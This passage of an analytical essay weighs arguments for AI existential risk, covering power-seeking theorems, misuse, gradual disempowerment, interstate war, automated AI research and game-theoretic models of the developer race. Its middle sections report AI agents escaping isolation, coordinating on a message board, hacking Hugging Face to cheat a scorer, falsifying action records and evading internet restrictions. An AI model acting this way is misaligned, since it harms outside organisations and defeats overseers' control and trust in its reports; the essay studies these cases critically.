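The usual support for steps 3 and 4 is the instrumental convergence thesis, which says that power helps an agent achieve almost any goal, so agents with very different goals will all seek it. Thorstad replies that this thesis runs three claims together:

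- Power would help an agent achieve a wide range of goals.
- A wide range of intelligent agents would probably pursue power.
- They would probably pursue it so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose control of its future.

Carlsmith's argument depends on the last claim, and the first does little to support it. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. For that claim to be true, an AI system would have to care so little about anything else that it would accept the ruin of humanity to gain power. Misalignment alone doesn't imply this, since a system that valued green tea slightly too highly would be misaligned but harmless.

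Some researchers have tried to prove that AI systems would seek power. Alexander Turner and colleagues (2021) defined the power of a state *s* as an agent's average ability to get what it values from there:

Power(*s*, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[*V*(*s*, γ) − *R*(*s*)]

*R*(*s*) is the reward for being in the state, *V* is the total reward from the best plan that starts there, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, is the weight the agent gives to later rewards. E is an average over the reward functions the agent might have. Subtracting *R*(*s*) leaves only future rewards, and the factor (1 − γ)/γ keeps the result finite when γ is close to 1. Turner and colleagues proved that under most reward functions a state that leaves more options open has at least as much power. Shutdown leaves only one option, so most reward functions favour avoiding it. Suppose a patient agent can either shut down or enter a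 room that leads to two other states, and it values shutdown and those two states at 1, 2 and 3 in some order. It prefers shutdown in only two of the six possible orders.

Thorstad accepts the mathematics but denies that it predicts a disaster. An agent could avoid shutdown without disempowering humanity. Engineers could also replace the single shutdown state with a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave, and by the same counting most reward functions would favour entering it. Either this would easily remove the danger, or an intelligent agent would see through the trick, in which case counting options is a poor guide to what intelligent agents do. Training also does not pick values at random. Most ways of reshuffling a decent person's values would make that person a criminal, but that is no reason to expect decent people to commit crimes.

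Thorstad adds that language models have a good grasp of morality, so they are less likely to pursue a badly stated goal regardless of the harm. He asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research. It refused and gave the right moral reasons.

Thorstad makes a strong case that the leading arguments don't establish that AI systems would seek catastrophic power, but he doesn't show that they wouldn't. Premise 1 requires only a probability large enough to matter, though the theorem no longer provides a way to estimate it. The point about moral understanding is easier to test, because a system might describe an action as wrong and still carry it out.

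### The Hugging Face incident and other breaches

In July 2026, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks by themselves, to test how well its models could exploit software flaws. It meant each agent to work alone without internet access. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. About 95% of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already public. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research.

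OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that the agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face servers and obtained a limited amount of private data. They also gained administrator access to a research cluster at OpenAI. All this began as an attempt to cheat on the test. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of its 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed. Most of the agents had already obtained the answers improperly, but they reasoned as if an automated scorer would check how they got them. They broke into Hugging Face largely to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, so the attack did not improve their scores.

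Investigators found that agents recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was unethical and outside their task, although Fortune (2026) had reported in late July that the AI "didn't know it was hacking". Over 90% of the 533 agents active on the message board during its main phase joined quickly anyway, though some refused. One agent hesitated to run unauthorised code, but ran it after another agent, which had no authority to give permission, posted "GO". GPT-4o's answer about tumours is therefore weak evidence of how an agent will behave after days of work on an impossible task.

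Wijk and colleagues also found that at least 20% of the agents they studied showed clear interest in tampering with the records of their actions. About 7% of the transcripts contained falsified entries, all of them small tests, and the agents said they were trying to fool the scorer, not people. Many agents also risked failing their own tasks by running experiments to help the others, and some ended their own runs this way. This behaviour fits LeCun's view that machines need not have a drive to preserve themselves, but the attack went ahead without such a drive.

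The missing safeguards made a large difference. OpenAI had software that monitors its models' reasoning but was not running it on these tests. The company estimates that its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. In later trials, the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold when they ran with the instructions and surrounding software of the public ChatGPT. In late May, an OpenAI team had seen agents using a message board, but the people who handled a related security incident in July did not understand what it meant. This is good evidence that weak safeguards lead to loss of control and that ordinary measures can prevent much of it.

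The incident is much weaker evidence about extinction. The agents were trying to pass a test, not to gain power over people, and their activity fell on 12 July after many of their runs had ended. The investigation did not cover whether they would have done worse things in other circumstances. The investigators had six days on site and had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved, to analyse most of the records. One investigator, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the attack a major warning shot that might be the last. The July records can support only part of that forecast about future systems.

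In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during misconfigured tests, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). In September the Associated Press reported that OpenAI agents had probed American government websites. Pistillo and colleagues classify the year's incidents as bounded loss of control, meaning that people could still contain the harm. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026) reports that the safety researcher Paul Christiano, who had long expected AI to develop gradually and become safe, now sees a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control very soon. He warned that most people could die. His change of mind deserves some weight, but the death of most people would be a global catastrophe and not necessarily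 an existential one.

To cause an existential catastrophe, misaligned systems would have to keep running outside their developers' computers, obtain money and equipment, and defeat every attempt to shut them down. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) suggests that more capable systems might form persistent networks that people could not easily contain. The systems would also need to maintain power stations and chip factories without human help, or to keep people working for them. The weakest part of the argument is therefore the claim that systems could go from misconduct that people can stop to holding power that people can never take back, and no incident so far has come close to that.

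### Biological and cyber attacks

Alignment doesn't stop a malicious user, so preventing misuse depends on refusals, filters that block dangerous answers, limits on who can use a model, and security against theft. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added these kinds of safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. Users can remove most of these safeguards from an open-weight model, leaving only defences outside the model, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA.

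The best direct evidence on novices comes from a randomised trial by the research group Active Site in the summer of 2025. It gave 153 people with little laboratory experience tasks that together resemble part of the work of producing a virus. One group could use AI models and the internet, and the other only the internet. In the AI group, 5.2% completed the core sequence of tasks, which was the trial's main endpoint, compared with 6.6% in the other group. The difference was not statistically significant, but only about four people in the AI group and five in the other succeeded, so the trial could have missed a real effect. A later analysis that pooled the tasks estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

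The trial is evidence against the claim that chatbots had already turned novices into capable biologists by mid-2025. It doesn't establish what the models of late 2026 can do, and it didn't test experts, who might gain more from AI because they can recognise and correct its mistakes. Even a clear benefit in the laboratory would not have shown that anyone could cause extinction. An attacker would still have to want to kill on that scale, make a pathogen that works outside the laboratory, release it widely, and overcome quarantine, vaccines and treatment.

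The weakest step in the argument is the claim that everyone would die. People live on remote islands, in Antarctic stations and aboard submarines, and some infected people would probably survive. Governments can close borders, and a disease that kills its hosts very quickly has less time to spread. In 2025 RAND, an American research organisation, examined whether nuclear war, engineered pathogens or deliberate climate change could cause human extinction. RAND found that extinction would be immensely difficult to cause by any of these means, but could not rule it out.

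Defenders of premise 1 have two replies. The first is that survivors might never rebuild advanced civilisation, which would be an existential catastrophe without extinction. There is little evidence on whether they would. The second is that a hostile AI system, unlike a natural epidemic, could look for survivors and attack again. This strengthens the case for worrying about loss of control but adds little to the case for worrying about misuse, because human attackers would need to survive and stay organised through their own epidemic. Misuse of AI in biology could plausibly kill millions of people, but it is a less convincing route to extinction.

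Cyber attacks are still less likely to cause an existential catastrophe on their own. An attacker could cut off electricity, water and hospital care for a large population, and many people might die before engineers restored them. But an attack on computers leaves the engineers alive, and they can repair machines or run some of them by hand. To threaten humanity's survival, a cyber attack would probably have to trigger something else, such as a nuclear war, or help a misaligned system escape control. Chan and colleagues also point out that AI can speed up cyber defence as well as cyber attacks, whereas people must still make vaccines and give them to each patient while a virus spreads by itself.

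### Gradual loss of human influence

Humanity could also lose control without an attack or a rebellious machine. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) observes that economies and governments serve people reasonably well partly because they need them. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of total spending in the economy, and pay for labour makes up about 60% of total income. Governments need citizens to pay taxes and soldiers to obey orders. People can vote, strike and boycott, and even a dictator who ignores votes needs enough people willing to work and fight.

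AI could make businesses and governments less dependent on ordinary people. A company that replaces staff with cheaper AI systems can undersell competitors that don't, which pressures them to do the same. As wages fall, people have less to spend and businesses have less reason to serve them. A state that taxes AI companies instead of workers may come to resemble an oil state, which can ignore its citizens because it doesn't rely on them for revenue. If it also automates its police and army, there will be no officers or soldiers who could refuse an order.

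Kulveit and colleagues argue that these changes reinforce each other. Companies that profit from AI can spend their profits on lobbying and shaping public opinion. Attempts to fix the problem can also shift it elsewhere. If a government taxes AI to support unemployed people, they become dependent on a state that no longer depends on them. People might remain comfortable for a long time while losing influence, but they could eventually be unable to afford land, energy or food because AI systems put the same resources to more profitable use. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* describes a similar sequence, from job losses to people being unable to meet basic needs.

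Testing individual models would not prevent a decline in human influence, because each system could do exactly what its owner asked. The relevant safeguards are limits on use, such as laws that reserve certain decisions for people, along with ways to measure how much influence people still have. California's SB 53 and the European AI Act's rules for frontier models do little about this danger. A government could therefore put safety first in testing frontier models and still let people lose influence.

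The strongest objection is that people would notice and resist. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that gradual scenarios include only the feedback that makes things worse and leave out strikes, political movements, conflict and changes of attitude, all of which have altered the course of earlier technologies. He adds that people respond to what they believe is coming, so the expectation of powerful AI could provoke an upheaval before the technology arrives.

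Kulveit and colleagues answer that companies and states which resist AI may lose out to those that adopt it, and that people will have less power to resist as their labour becomes less valuable. The timing of resistance therefore matters a great deal, because a general strike is a serious threat only while factories need workers. The weakest step in the argument is the claim that the loss of power would be permanent, since people would have to fail to reverse it throughout the years in which they still could. Jedlička's objection makes a smooth loss of power less likely, but the conflict he expects could itself be violent.

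### War between states

The race for AI could cause a war before any system escaped control. Chan and colleagues describe how a state might use rapid progress in AI to turn a modest military lead into a decisive one, for instance in cyberspace. A rival that expected this might attack first, or threaten to, while it still had a chance. The missing safeguard is a way for states to limit the race and show each other that they have done so, such as an agreed pace of development with inspections. Better laboratory tests wouldn't help much, because a rival might fear a perfectly controlled system more than an unreliable one.

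For this to end in an existential catastrophe, a government would have to believe that its rival was about to gain a permanent advantage, decide that war was less dangerous than waiting, and attack. The war would then have to become nuclear and leave the survivors unable to recover. States have often chosen to wait. The United States, for example, considered attacking China's nuclear programme in the 1960s but did not. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, but no wider war followed. AI may be different if a lead can grow within months. However, AI capabilities may also spread to rivals or favour defence, which would reduce the incentive to strike.

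The step from nuclear war to permanent ruin is the weakest in the argument. Even a war that killed most people would leave survivors in many countries, and nobody knows whether they could rebuild. The AI race could plausibly cause a global catastrophe through war, but the existential risk comes mainly from nuclear weapons that already exist.

### How automated AI research could shorten every route

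All four routes become more dangerous as AI systems become more capable, but LeCun doubts that language models will ever be capable enough. He argues that they learn mainly from text, which contains little of what a child or animal learns by watching and acting in the physical world. In his view, a system without an internal model of that world can't reliably predict the effects of its actions, so it can't make long plans that work, and training a larger one on more text won't solve the problem. If LeCun is right, a language model's plan to take over the world would soon fail.

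LeCun does expect machines of other designs to reach human-level intelligence, so he disputes the path and timing more than the possibility. Some dangerous work also requires little knowledge of the physical world. Hacking takes place inside computers, where a system can try something and see the result at once. Much of the research that produces better AI also takes place there, perhaps including work on the new designs that LeCun thinks necessary.

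Pistillo and colleagues collect the companies' latest figures on how much of this research AI systems now do:

- At Anthropic, the company's model Claude had written more than 90% of newly merged code as of November 2026.
- Claude "led" 26% of Anthropic's research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. "Leading" means completing work with only high-level human supervision.
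- About 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at Anthropic at any one time in August.
- OpenAI's research organisation used 5.7 workdays of agent effort for each human workday as of November.

The companies chose and calculated these measures themselves, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings behind the 26%. Lines of code and agent workdays also measure activity, which can grow much faster than useful results. A recent METR finding, which Pistillo and colleagues cite, is closer to a measure of progress. Anthropic's models have been improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, and METR thinks the company's internal AI systems are probably contributing. Many important tasks are not well specified, so the faster improvement may not extend to them.

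Chan and colleagues explain that such progress might accelerate because better AI systems do more research, which produces still better systems. In the extreme case, which they call an intelligence explosion, years of advances take months or less. They calculate that if AI reached expert level at today's running costs, one company's computers could support the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers. The paper's 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic.

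Several things could slow the process. New ideas become harder to find, experiments need computing power, useful data may run short, and training a large model can take three months or more. One measure of whether progress would accelerate is *r*, the returns to research effort after full automation. Progress accelerates if *r* is above 1 and fades if it is below 1. Chan and colleagues cite estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 from three areas of AI research. If *r* stayed in that range and nothing else held research back, progress would become ten times faster than today within about a year and a half. The second condition is hard to meet, and the estimates rest on limited data.

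Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask whether the present loop already sustains its own acceleration. Acceleration is self-sustaining if progress keeps getting faster without any increase in human researchers or computing power. They express the condition in elasticities, where an elasticity is the percentage change in one quantity that follows from a 1% change in another:

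ε₁ + ε₂ × ε₃ > 1

Here ε₁ is the direct effect of better algorithms on the discovery of further improvements, ε₂ is the effect of better algorithms on AI capabilities, and ε₃ is the effect of those capabilities on the discovery of new algorithms. With invented values of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.8, the total is 0.8 and progress gradually slows. If AI became more useful in research, raising ε₃ to 1.4, the total would be 1.1 and progress would speed up.

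When Cunningham and colleagues applied the model to real data, they found that the loop would sustain itself only if a one-point rise on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined score of AI performance, made AI research at least 15% more productive. They roughly estimate that the gain has been about 9% since coding agents appeared, so the loop is not yet self-sustaining, though it seems to be getting stronger. The estimates of *r* don't contradict this result, because they apply to research after full automation, while the 9% applies to research that still depends on people. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) adds that growth towards infinity in a finite time is harder to reach than recent economic models suggest, because the time taken by each trip around the loop would have to shrink towards zero. But much slower growth could still overwhelm a society.

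Faster research would make loss of control more likely by giving people less time and fewer chances to find misalignment. Pistillo and colleagues describe a "misalignment cycle" in which a misaligned system helps train or test its more capable successor and passes on its faults. People already check very little of AI agents' work. At Anthropic, staff review about 50 of the roughly 100,000 records of agent activity that monitoring software flags each week. People still set the main research priorities and decide which models to release, so they can interrupt the cycle if they notice it.

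AI might make it easier for malicious actors to design a pathogen years before governments could produce vaccines quickly. Gradual disempowerment would leave workers and voters less time to organise while employers and armies still needed them. In a race between states, a lead of a few months would be worth more, so a rival would have a stronger reason to attack and less time to negotiate.

Automation could also speed up work on safeguards, though the gain depends partly on how much of the automated workforce developers assign to it. Chan and colleagues allow that AI systems might surpass people in narrow fields such as mathematics long before they do so generally, which would give society more time.

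## Why competition leads developers to spend too little on safety

Premise 2 is that competition leads developers to provide fewer safeguards than they would if they bore all the losses from a disaster. A frontier developer keeps most of the reward for being first but bears only part of those losses, so it can profit from risks that are bad for the world as a whole. Economists call the losses that fall on other people an externality.

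Suppose, with invented figures, that skipping a month of tests raises a company's chance of winning a $500 billion market by two percentage points and the chance of a disaster by a tenth of a point. The disaster would cost the world $100 trillion, but the company can't lose more than everything it has, say $1 trillion. On average, skipping the tests gains the company $10 billion and costs it $1 billion, so a company that cares only about profit will skip them, even though this costs the world an average of $100 billion.

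A company's managers would die in an existential catastrophe too, so they have a reason besides money to care about safety. But a manager who fears for her own life and her family's is considering only a few of the eight billion lives at risk. Competitors can also provide too little safety even when a disaster would destroy everything each of them values.

### Racing to the Precipice

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus *s*, so precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. Every team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity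 between the teams. Enmity ranges from 0, where a team doesn't care who wins, to 1, where it regards a rival's success as no better than a disaster.

Suppose the teams know one another's capabilities, and the leader is ahead of the next team by *D*. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the follower has two options:

- It can let the leader win, which is worth *s*(1 − *e*) to it on average.
- It can cut its own safety to just below *s* − *D* and win, which is worth almost *s* − *D*.

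Overtaking is better for the follower if *s* − *D* > *s*(1 − *e*), which simplifies to *s* > *D*/*e*. The leader wants as much safety as possible without losing the race, so it chooses *D*/*e* when *D* is below *e*, and complete safety otherwise. Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula and explain that, at this level of safety, the follower's gain from winning no longer makes up for the extra risk.

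With a lead of 0.2 and *e* = 1, the leader's safety is 0.2 and the risk of disaster is 80%. If *e* = 0.5, the leader's safety is 0.4 and the risk is 60%. The follower is then indifferent between letting the leader win and overtaking it, because each is worth 0.2 to the follower. A team with no rivals would choose complete safety, so competition causes all of the risk in both cases. Overtaking would lower the chance that anyone gets a working AI, and it creates an externality because the follower ignores what the leader would lose.

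Leads vary, so Armstrong and colleagues also work out the average risk. If each team's capability is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, their formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

| | Every team knows all capabilities | No team knows any capability, even its own |
|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 1 | 67% | 50% |
| Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | 42% | 0% |
| Five teams, *e* = 1 | 83% | 80% |

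Less enmity between teams makes the race safer, while more teams make it more dangerous in both of these cases. The race is also more dangerous when teams know where they stand, which surprised Armstrong and colleagues. Two teams that know they are nearly level will both cut safety heavily, whereas a team that doesn't know where it stands can't tell whether cutting safety would change the result.

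These percentages depend on strong assumptions and are not forecasts. The model assumes that each team chooses its level of safety once, that it can't respond to what the others do, and that only the first AI matters. It also assumes that precautions always slow a team down, which leaves out safety work that also improves the product. If customers preferred the safer system, the leader could add some safety without giving the follower a chance to overtake it.

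### Whether a greater danger slows the race

One would expect competitors to take more care as the possible disaster gets worse. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that they may not. In his model two rivals are close to deploying artificial general intelligence (AGI), which can do any intellectual task that people can. Let *V* be the value of a working AGI, π the probability that it is safe, *C* the cost of a disaster to each player and *I* the cost of deployment. If the winner takes everything, the payoffs are:

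Deploy first: π*V* − (1 − π)*C* − *I*

Wait while the rival deploys: −(1 − π)*C*

The disaster term is the same in both lines, so it cancels when a player compares them. Deploying first is better whenever π*V* is greater than *I*, however large *C* is. With *V* = 4, π = 0.5, *I* = 1 and *C* = 10, deploying gives −4 and waiting gives −5. If *C* rises to 1,000, the payoffs are −499 and −500, and deploying is still better by 1. Both players would prefer that nobody deployed. Players deploy at an expected loss within a range of values that Tan calls the "suicide region". In this example it runs from *V* = 2 to *V* = 12 when *C* is 10, and a larger *C* widens it.

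Fear of a disaster can even speed up the race. A developer that thinks it is safer than its rival has a further reason to deploy first, which Tan calls the saviour premium. This premium equals *C* multiplied by the difference between the two developers' probabilities of safety, so it grows with the size of the disaster. A developer that is right about its own safety does make the world safer by deploying before a more reckless rival. But at most one of the two can be the safer developer, and in the model, both have a reason to hurry if each believes it is the safer one.

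Tan's result depends on the assumption that if one player waits, the rival will deploy at once and just as dangerously, so waiting never makes a disaster less likely. He accepts that a nuclear standoff is different, because a country that doesn't strike may well survive. He also cites a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon in which a large enough danger does make two players cooperate, if they choose before the race begins.

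*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) drops the assumption that the rival will go ahead regardless. In its model, two firms continuously choose how fast to develop, from a complete pause to full speed, and each can respond to the other. Safety knowledge advances at a fixed fraction *g* of full speed. There is no danger while the more capable firm stays within what safety knowledge allows. Beyond that point, there is a constant threat of a disaster that would end both firms' profits, and the threat doesn't shrink as the gap widens. A leader that pauses therefore reduces the danger.

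The outcome depends on λ, roughly the rate at which disasters occur if both firms race. It also depends on α, the rate at which a firm's profit grows with its own capability, and β, the rate at which it falls as the rival's capability grows:

- If λ < (1 − *g*)(α − β), the firms race.
- If λ lies between (1 − *g*)(α − β) and (1 − *g*)α, they may either race or pace themselves to safety knowledge.
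- If λ > (1 − *g*)α, racing forever is no longer stable, but pacing is.

With α = 2, β = 1 and *g* = ½, the limits are 0.5 and 1. Fudenberg and Koh use λ = 0.9 as an example. Both firms would be better off if both paced, but a leader that slows down while its rival keeps racing earns 0.3396 for each unit of its initial profit, compared with 0.3448 if it races immediately. The leader therefore slows down only if it expects its rival to do the same.

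AI competition is popularly described as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an online essay by a philosophy teacher, disputes that description. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the race is not a prisoner's dilemma in this middle range of danger, because racing is a company's best choice only if its rival is going to race. Changing what companies expect of one another could therefore be enough to change what they do.

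Voluntary restraint may be harder in the real industry than in the model. In the model, both firms know exactly how far safety knowledge has come, and it advances whether or not they pay for it. Even when pacing is stable, a leader that starts far beyond what safety knowledge allows will keep racing, because waiting for it to catch up would cost too much. On the other hand, the firms in the model care only about lost profits, and Fudenberg and Koh note that any concern for the public would make pacing easier.

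In Fudenberg and Koh's model, secrecy makes pacing harder because a firm that develops a model internally can build a larger lead before its rival reacts. When the danger is moderate, pacing works only if the delay before the rival sees the model is short enough. Armstrong and colleagues find instead that information about rivals increases the danger, because the teams in their model choose only once and use the information to decide how much safety to sacrifice. Firms that can respond over time can also use it to check that a rival is still cooperating. Real developers make new decisions all the time, so Fudenberg and Koh's result is probably the better guide for laboratories that use their most capable models internally before releasing them.

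### The number of competitors and the size of the effect

Competition between AI developers may increase a danger they all share. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) studies firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. It finds that when the same total resources are spread over more firms, the industry puts a larger share into speed. Above a critical number of firms, all of them keep racing even though they expect reaching AGI to do them more harm than good. Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it had taken part in the race, so it may as well try to win (UChicago Harris, 2026).

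In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (November 2026), the economist Li Gan tried to estimate how much of the danger comes from competition for the prize and how much from the externality. Gan models three laboratories during a "takeoff", the period between AI that automates machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each laboratory chooses what share of its computing power to devote to making its models more capable. A laboratory that arrives early is more likely to win a commercial prize, but a catastrophe caused by any laboratory destroys the value of all three.

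A laboratory in this model will accept another month of delay only if the month removes enough danger. Gan calls the amount it requires its hurdle. For *N* laboratories the racing hurdle is

*Nr* + κ(*N* − 1)*p*,

where *r* is the monthly cost of waiting for profits, κ measures how much an early arrival improves the odds of winning, and *p* is the prize's share of the industry's value. With Gan's figures the hurdle comes to about 8.3% a month. Ordinary impatience for profits supplies 0.25 points of this. Another 0.5 points arise because each laboratory counts only a third of the danger it adds, and the contest supplies the remaining 7.5. If the three acted as one company, the hurdle would be only 0.25%, because together they would bear all of the danger and one of them would win the prize in any case.

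| Arrangement | Computing power spent on capability research | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Three laboratories race | 50% | 75% |
| They still compete for the prize, but each counts all the danger it adds | 3.1% | 33% |
| Each counts a third of its danger, but speed doesn't help to win the prize | 0.33% | 12% |
| A common rule binds all three | 0.06% | 6% |
| One laboratory follows that rule alone | 0.06% for that one, 35% for the others | 57% |

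The takeoff takes 18 months when laboratories race and 69 months under the common rule. If the rule could delay the takeoff by at most a year, the probability of catastrophe would still be 47%.

The share of the danger that the contest explains depends on which of the two forces Gan removes first. Removing the contest closes 91% of the gap between racing and the common rule if he removes it first, and 39% if he removes it after the other force, for an average of 65%. The order matters because the forces multiply each other. A laboratory that ignores two thirds of the danger responds three times as strongly to any reward for speed.

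Premise 2 is about what developers would do if they bore the losses, so the relevant comparison is between the first two rows of the table. In Gan's model, making each laboratory count all the danger it adds cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 33%, even though the laboratories still compete. The model includes only the laboratories' own losses. If they also counted the harm to everyone else, they would have even more reason to slow down.

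These percentages rest on assumptions rather than measurements, so the size of the effect is less robust than its direction. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. He also assumed that racing laboratories would spend half their computing power on capability research, then set the strength of the contest to produce that result. The contest therefore dominates the hurdle largely because of his assumptions. When he starts from a 25% probability of catastrophe instead, the common rule lowers it only to about 4%, and the contest's average share of the gap falls to 44%. No value of κ reproduces the assumed race if the takeoff takes less than about 13 months, or if the probability at full speed is below about 12%.

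Gan also applies the model to the White House Accord, whose controls and audits are voluntary and set no limit on speed. He concludes that the Accord won't slow the race, because each laboratory gains as much from speeding up as before. It could still lower the danger by making laboratories spend more on safety. If every laboratory raised the safety share of its computing power from 5% to 25%, the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 54%. The drop would be larger if the laboratories didn't respond by raising the share they put into capability research from 50% to 75%. A 21-point reduction would still be a large benefit, though the model can't predict whether audits would raise safety spending that much.

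### An experiment with paired players

All these models assume that developers calculate their interests correctly. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) instead observed 338 people in a simple race, played in pairs, in which they chose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development. A safe choice moved a player forward one step, while an unsafe one moved them a step and a half and paid more immediately. Each unsafe choice also raised the player's own risk of a setback if they won or tied, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%. The race lasted at least five rounds, after which each further round had a one-in-five chance of being the last.

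The researchers had predicted that a higher maximum risk would make people play more safely, and that cautious people would make fewer unsafe choices. The data supported neither prediction. People often chose the unsafe option even when the maximum risk was 90%. In a later, exploratory analysis, players were more likely to choose it after their opponent had done so. Falling behind also seemed to encourage unsafe choices, but this result was statistically significant in only one of the two main versions of the analysis.

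The experiment gives modest support to the idea that one competitor's recklessness makes its rivals more reckless. The researchers found this pattern after their own predictions had failed, so it should be replicated before anyone relies on it. The experiment also left out harm to outsiders, because players risked only their own winnings, and the players were not companies with lawyers, investors and safety teams.

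### What the companies have done

Anthropic supplied some of the clearest evidence for premise 2 in February 2026, when it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards its models need. The new version dropped the company's pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The leader's safety also depends on the size of its lead in the model of Armstrong and colleagues. Anthropic may have believed that pausing alone would leave less careful companies to build the most advanced models, but even then, competition changed its policy.

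Later in the year, companies did slow down:

- On 18 August OpenAI said it had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks. It kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August.
- On 31 August Anthropic said it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused some riskier kinds of training for several weeks.
- On 20 September an OpenAI agent got around a restriction on its internet access during training. The company stopped that run and said it would pause other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models.
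- On 28 September the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised tasks in internal tests.

These decisions are evidence against any theory in which companies race regardless of the danger, as Tan's players do, because no law required the decisions and delays cost money.

### Amodei's call for pacing and Sacks's reply

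On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published "We Must Pace the Frontier", an essay that argued for slowing the development of AI capabilities so that safety research and institutions could catch up. His earlier essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, had described political institutions as very slow. According to the news agency ANI, the September essay proposed placing outside evaluators inside the companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating globally. Anthropic committed to bringing in evaluators without waiting for others, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to match that. Fudenberg and Koh report that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk also voiced support for pacing. More than 1,300 computer scientists then signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", urging the US government to support an international effort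 to develop the tools needed for pacing.

Anthropic thus acted alone on the step that need not slow it down, but wanted other developers to join it in taking the rest. This behavior fits a firm in Fudenberg and Koh's middle range, where slowing down benefits a firm only if its rivals do the same, but it would also fit a firm that wanted credit for restraint without giving anything up.

David Sacks, who chairs the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, was suspicious of the companies' motives. In a post on 13 September, which The Tribune's *Frontier AI slowdown debate intensifies as David Sacks urges voluntary action* quotes at length, he told them to "go ahead" and slow down. He argued that OpenAI and Anthropic set the frontier themselves, so they could slow it whenever they judged their unreleased models too dangerous. He said they already had reasons to be careful, because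 they faced heavy product liability if their models enabled a damaging cyberattack and customers would turn away from models that behaved unpredictably. He wrote that refusing to slow down unless they got the regulations they favoured would look like blackmail.

In the longer text in Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026), a conservative commentary that agrees with him, Sacks also told the companies to stop pretending that they needed an antitrust exemption to form a cartel. He said METR is not independent because it is intertwined with Anthropic's investors and staff. In an interview with CBS News, *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* (2026), he said of fears about AI, "I think this is becoming a panic."

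Sacks is right that a company needs no permission to pause, as the August pauses confirm. He also has a point about commercial motives, since a model that breaks into other companies' computers is a bad product. Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, similarly said his laboratory was putting a growing share of its effort into alignment because people need agents that reliably do what they ask. Armstrong and colleagues assume that safety only slows a team down, which is too pessimistic when the same work makes a model both safer and more reliable.

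But a company that is free to pause may not find it worthwhile. In Gan's model, one laboratory slowing down alone reduces the danger only 27% as much as the same limit would if it bound all three. In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, by contrast, one company's credible commitment to safety leads rivals to slow down as well. Even so, Bueno de Mesquita told UChicago Harris that firms may support regulation because common limits ease the pressure to sacrifice safety. A company's request for regulation can therefore be sincere, but it can also be self-serving, because the same limits may protect established firms from newcomers, and we can't tell which it is from the company's statements alone.

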